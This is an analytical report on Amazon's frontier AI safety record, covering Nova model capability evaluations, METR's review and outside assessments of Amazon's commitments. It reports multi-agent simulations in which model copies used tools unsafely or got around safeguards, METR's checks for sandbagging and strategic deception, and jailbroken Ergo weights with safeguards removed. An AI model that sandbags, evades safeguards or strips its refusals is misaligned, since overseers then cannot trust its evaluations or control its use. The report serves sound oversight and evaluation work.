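Cybench has 40 challenges, each worth 2.5 percentage points, so Premier solved one without guidance and three with it, while Nova 2.0 Lite solved four without guidance and six with it. Krishna and colleagues call this a "7.5% performance uplift", but the gain is 7.5 percentage points, so the unguided score quadrupled and the guided score doubled. Both scores are still low, and most of the gain came on the easier challenges. These results don't suggest that either model could find valuable new vulnerabilities.

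Premier's low score is harder to interpret because its protections were switched on. In at least one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it could finish. Amazon's evaluators attribute some other failures to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge", meaning that the model held back. If they are right, the score understates what Premier can do. The Framework separates maximal capability evaluations from safeguards evaluations, but Amazon mixed them for Premier. Its internal security teams tried to get the model to write malware and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software, and they mainly reported that the guardrails worked.

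For Nova 2.0 Lite, testers used Hack The Box, which offers realistic practice networks. They let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", and no material uplift. Krishna and colleagues don't give the number of testers or tasks, so readers can't judge how reliable the result is.

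That report also words the threshold inconsistently. The Framework refers to "a moderately skilled actor", but the report's introduction to the cyber tests describes the threshold as enabling "a non-expert". That is a higher bar for the model, since a novice needs far more help than someone who already knows the basics. The conclusion on the Hack The Box tests returns to "moderately skilled actors", so the difference is more likely due to careless drafting than to a change of policy.

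Nemesys worked on the tests for CBRN weapons and METR on those for automated AI research, but neither report names an outside reviewer for the cyber tests. This is a serious gap because a strong coding model will probably reach the cyber threshold before the others.

### Automated AI research, and what METR checked

Amazon tested both Nova models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. It published excerpts and commentary but no overall score for either. Both models failed a task that involved repairing a language model with a damaged component. In another task, Nova 2.0 Lite sped up a training run by trial and error. In a third, it kept redesigning a model and never trained it, although the task required it to. These failures suggest that the models are far from able to replace a laboratory's researchers.

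For Premier, Amazon also ran 100 rounds of simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal. Other AI models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely or got around safeguards. The judges flagged behaviour in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon attributes the difference to a more capable model having more complex interactions. It reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold, but the threshold concerns the automation of research, so the behaviour could still have been unsafe. The report on Nova 2.0 Lite lists "multi-agent stress tests" among its methods but gives no results from them.

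METR reviewed the evidence on automated research for both models. For Premier, it read the transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and rescored the answers by hand. Every solution either did not work or was clearly worse than the reference solution. METR found no sign of sabotage or strategic deception in the simulations. However, it noted that filters had been running and advised Amazon to repeat some tests with safeguards off to help rule out sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability.

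Krishna and colleagues print METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite in full. METR believes that the model does not cross the automated R&D threshold, a view it based mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to rule out "severe under-elicitation" (tests that fail to draw out what a model can do) and to put an upper limit on how long the model could have been in internal use before release. METR does not mention whether Amazon ran the tests with safeguards off.

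In the introductions to both reports, Amazon writes that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release. That claim goes further than METR's statement supports. METR judged one of the three thresholds, and it did not discuss the safeguards or declare the model safe in its statement. METR's website lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot assessments of frontier risk, but METR does not appear to have published its own account of either Nova review.

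### When the reports came out, and which models they cover

Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation at launch, in the model's documentation. Nova Premier launched on 30 April 2025, and its evaluation followed in July. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), a review of one of Amazon's disclosures by the Irish research group AIAL, dates the publication of the Nova 2 Lite model to 2 December 2025. The model's evaluation is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks later.

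In the abstract of Premier's model card, Amazon mentions "integrated safety measures" but gives no threshold results. It uses nearly the same phrase in the abstract of the Nova 2 family's card. In both cases, customers were already using the model when the detailed evidence appeared. Amazon may still have done the testing on time, and a sentence or two in the model card might be enough to keep the promise.

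No comparable reports seem to be public for the other Nova 2 models, which are Nova 2 Pro, Nova 2 Omni and Nova 2 Sonic. Krishna and colleagues wrote that Amazon would publish reports on other Nova models as they became generally available, so a missing report breaks that promise only once the model is generally available. They also treat their results as "indicative" for Nova Act, an agent that runs on a customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite. That is a bit generous, because customising a model to act on its own could make it more capable in the areas the tests cover.

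### Ergo and open weights

Amazon's Frontier Model Research group announced Ergo on 1 December 2026. The two Nova evaluations came from a different group, Nova Responsible AI. Searches up to 5 December found neither a critical capability evaluation of Ergo nor a technical report. The benchmark tables in Amazon's launch announcement cover coding, science and professional work. Amazon may have run the tests without publishing them, or may have summarised them in the model card it posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

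Amazon markets Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so it can't easily argue that the Framework doesn't apply. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of every other open-weight model Amazon tested and of OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. Ergo's skill at software engineering is the best reason to check closely whether it reaches the cyber threshold.

One form of protection is the licence, which permits commercial use, alteration and resale but forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo* for the German site KIberblick. A day after the release, he found versions with the safeguards bypassed already circulating on Hugging Face. Using them breaches the licence, which may deter a company but will hardly deter someone planning a crime.

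The Framework's filters and monitoring can still protect Ergo on Bedrock, but not on someone else's machines. Users there can also train away the model's refusals. Removing hazardous material from the training data is the Framework's most durable safeguard because the model never learns that material, though a user could add it back through fine-tuning. Removing the material also does little to prevent hacking, which uses the same skills that make a coding model useful.

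Size is a practical obstacle. According to Cornelißen, the smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. A home computer can't run it, but anyone with enough money can rent the hardware, and a host could offer an altered version to people without it.

The better filters and increased monitoring that Krishna and colleagues describe as Amazon's response to the radiological finding for Nova 2.0 Lite would have no effect on a downloaded copy of Ergo. The extra training that Gupta and colleagues describe would help only until someone removed it. The decision to release an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the maximal capability evaluation. Publishing the results eight weeks after release, as Amazon did with Nova 2.0 Lite, would be too late to affect that decision, because Amazon can't take the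 weights back.

The best argument for releasing Ergo anyway is that it may add little to what is already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, beats it on most of the public benchmarks that Amazon reports, so a criminal who wanted an open model could already get a stronger one. This argument is fair for hacking in particular, where the Framework measures uplift against existing tools. But Ergo does better on some coding tests, and a model that is weaker on average may be at least as good at finding vulnerabilities, so Amazon would need to test that directly.

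## What have outside assessors found about Amazon's record?

Outside assessors have mostly placed Amazon in the middle of the industry. On the White House Commitments, it scored above most signatories but below OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its Framework got the median grade in a comparison of twelve frameworks. Nearly all of these assessors worked from public documents, so their scores measure what Amazon has disclosed or promised and are much weaker evidence of what it does.

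### Amazon's score on the White House Commitments

The fullest assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024.

The researchers turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the pledges' wording, such as whether the company red-teams its models internally. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, which for Amazon was Nova, then less than a month old.

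Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but there were only two possible answers and companies earned about half the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

Amazon scored 20 out of 30, or 66.7%, tying with Meta for fifth place. OpenAI led with 83.3%, the mean was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Amazon finished two indicators, or 6.7 percentage points, behind fourth-placed Microsoft. The scorers often disagreed at first, so a gap that small doesn't mean much.

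Wang and colleagues call it striking that the top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The scoring method partly explains this result, because Amazon earned two of its points for belonging to the forum. Nine of Amazon's points are based at least partly on a single statement by the company about its own progress.

Amazon did best on watermarking (four out of four) and public reporting (six out of seven). It did worst on red teaming, the security of model weights, and work on society's greatest challenges, with one out of three on each. The total gives more weight to pledges with many indicators. If each of the eight pledges counted equally, Amazon would score 61%, slightly behind Meta.

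### The ten points Amazon missed

| Indicator | Why Amazon got no point |
|---|---|
| External red teaming | No relevant evidence found |
| Red teaming that covers all the listed risks | No evidence of tests for self-replication or for the effects of tool use and system interaction |
| Sharing information with governments | No relevant evidence found |
| Insider-threat detection | No evidence specific to Nova |
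| Limiting access to model weights | No evidence that only the staff who need the weights can get them |
| Bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws | No relevant evidence found |
| Reporting the results of adversarial testing | Amazon described its red teaming but not the results |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Amazon trains staff on fairness and privacy, but nothing showed that it empowers the team |
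| Supporting frontier AI for society's greatest challenges | Its work on drug development and energy use was a commercial service |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No relevant evidence found |

Some of these misses reflect more on the industry, or on the wording of the pledges, than on Amazon. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection earned the one for trust and safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for covering all the listed risks and for sharing information with governments, the latter through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Amazon had joined the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members shared non-public information there.

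Wang and colleagues' finding of "no relevant evidence" on external red teaming looks like a mistake. They themselves write that Amazon reports using external red teaming when they explain the missing point for adversarial testing. Amazon had also told the British government in 2023 that outside vendors took part. Wang and colleagues may have wanted more detail than Amazon gave, but their wording is too strong.

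Amazon got the point for watermarking audio because its Nova models did not produce audio at the time. It has since released speech models under the Nova Sonic name, so it would now have to watermark their audio to get that point.

Amazon scored one point out of three on weight security, which is above both of the averages the study gives, 17% and 22.9%. The table of indicator scores supports the higher average, with 11 points awarded out of a possible 48. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the table but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Without those points, the average would be 17%. According to the text, no company got full marks on this pledge, which suggests that the table is wrong, but the overall mean of 53.3% includes Palantir's three points.

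### What a score based on disclosure can show

Insider-threat detection illustrates the method's limits. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no credit for it. Their discussion credits only Anthropic, whose safety policy mentions an insider risk programme, although their table also credits Palantir. Weeks after the cut-off, Amazon published the Framework, which describes insider-threat monitoring and applies to the frontier models Amazon develops. A scorer would probably award the point today, though a strict one might object that the Framework describes AWS's general security and not a programme for Nova.

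In the meantime, Amazon may have changed only what it published. Most of the security measures in the Framework were already AWS practice, so the company probably had this monitoring when it scored zero. The extra point also wouldn't show that the monitoring works. That would require a test, such as having a trusted employee try to copy the weights.

Amazon's total would probably be higher now. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* names an outside firm that tested the model and gives results, which should earn the points for external red teaming and for adversarial testing. That would bring the total to 22 out of 30, or 73%. The Framework's passages on insider threats and access controls could add two more points, raising it to 80%, Anthropic's score in 2024. This is a rough estimate from a few documents, and Amazon might not rise in the ranking, because other companies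 have also published more.

The choice of flagship could change the result again. Wang and colleagues gave Meta, whose main models had open weights at the time, no points for weight security. If they treated Ergo as Amazon's flagship, Amazon might lose points for weight security, and its points for safety reporting would depend on what it has published about Ergo.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving public evidence. A company may also have good reasons to keep security details private. Still, Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without disadvantaging themselves, and that future commitments should come with a public report on what each company has done, perhaps after six months.

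That recommendation seems right, because outsiders currently can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without saying so. The study provides good evidence on the sixth pledge, where Amazon did well, but its evidence on the other pledges is only suggestive.

### Earlier checks, in 2023 and 2024

Amazon did worse in an earlier comparison. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the safety policies that six companies had published at the British government's request before the Bletchley summit. They compared each policy with the government's list of 42 best practices, giving two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met and none for the rest.

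Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave Amazon 58%, an E on their scale. Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74% and Meta 48%. They found Amazon's response short and less detailed than the others, though they praised its section on the physical security of data centres. Amazon lost points on reporting and information sharing because its response did not mention model cards, consider sharing more information with governments or commit to third-party audits.

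The assessors called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of it. The government published its list on the same day as the companies' policies, so a low score may partly reflect that a company had answered different questions. The criticism about audits still applies, but the one about model cards is out of date because Amazon now publishes them for Nova.

In July 2024, a year after the White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Amazon and all the others except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had made progress on red teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Her check relied on brief replies from the companies,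 so it was less thorough than the later study, but the two largely agree.

Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same time, helps explain why such checks rarely find a clear breach. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told the site that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. For instance, the wording on bug bounties was so loose that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. He specifically criticised OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google, but not Amazon.

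Amazon viewed the voluntary approach more favourably. Its vice president of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments around the world. In a statement on responsible AI about a year into the process, Amazon called fears about the technology "understandable yet still largely abstract" and praised a "public-private consensus approach". Neither statement addresses the complaint that the public can't check the results.

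### How open Amazon is about its models

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. The mean score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, while Amazon's score fell by less than ten points. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), places Amazon and the four other Frontier Model Forum members in the study in the middle of the ranking. It suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

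Amazon submitted its own answers. Only 30% of the companies that the Stanford team contacted agreed to do so, down from 74% in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* lists those answers, which concern Nova Premier, alongside the scores. Amazon earned 10 points on the first 45 indicators, which deal mostly with training data, computing power and the model itself. It was one of six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

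Many of the missing points have little to do with catastrophic risk. They concern matters such as water use, licensing fees and the pay of data workers. A few matter more here:

- Amazon does not disclose how much computing power it used to train Premier, the figure on which the Californian and European legal thresholds depend.
- It does not disclose how it divides computing power among its teams, so outsiders can't see what share goes to safety work.
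- It published prompts for repeating some of its capability tests, but no code, and its materials left out four of the 16 evaluations.

Amazon also earned a point for stating that it gives nobody specialised access to its Nova models, such as early access or deeper access for researchers. The indicator measures disclosure, so a company that clearly says it grants no such access scores the same as one with a generous programme. The lack of access is bad for safety, because outsiders can test a model more thoroughly if they get it before release or with its filters off.

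The Stanford team changed the index's indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder, so part of the fall in scores reflects a stricter test. Separately, AI Accountability Lab's *Amazon Nova 2*, part of a check on the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires, found no such summary for the model.

### Grades for the Framework

Amazon published a safety framework, as the Seoul Commitments required, but some signatories did not. In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later reported that six signatories still had no framework.

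Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management. They graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if a framework doesn't mention it, 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it, 25% if it is partly addressed, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

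| Area | Amazon | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 23% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 22% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Amazon tied with Microsoft for sixth place. It scored slightly above the median on safeguards and governance, and furthest below the median on identifying risks. One criterion for identifying risks is whether a company has a process for discovering kinds of danger it has not yet thought of. No company scored above 10% on this criterion, though Amazon was among the few to suggest that red teaming might turn up new risks.

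METR found eight of its nine common elements in the same document. This is compatible with the 18% score, because METR checked whether a policy contains each element, while Stelling and colleagues graded how fully and firmly it commits the company. The Framework covers most of the expected elements, but in little detail.

Amazon's 18% is also less bad than it sounds, because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard taken from industries with decades of practice. No company reached 50% in any area, and a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score only 51%. That 51% is probably the fairer target for Amazon, since other AI companies have already made each commitment in the combined framework.

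The grades cover only what the frameworks promise, so a company that does more than it has written down would score too low, and one that breaks its promises would score too high. Amazon gets no credit for its large uplift study or for the figures its staff later put on terms like "material uplift", because neither is in the Framework. SaferAI may have a conflict of interest because, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these may not be its latest grades for Amazon.

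The best-known safety ranking, the Future of Life Institute's index, left Amazon out of its summer 2026 edition. The institute graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It chose them mainly by their models' places on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier AI, with some allowance for region. Amazon's absence is therefore not a judgement on its safety.

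This means Amazon was left out of a broader assessment than SaferAI's. The institute's seven reviewers look at how companies test their models as well as what they promise, and one indicator is whether a company runs uplift trials with human participants. Amazon might have done fairly well on that one. The reviewers also consider whistleblower protection and how companies control the AI they use internally, and the Framework contains little about internal use.
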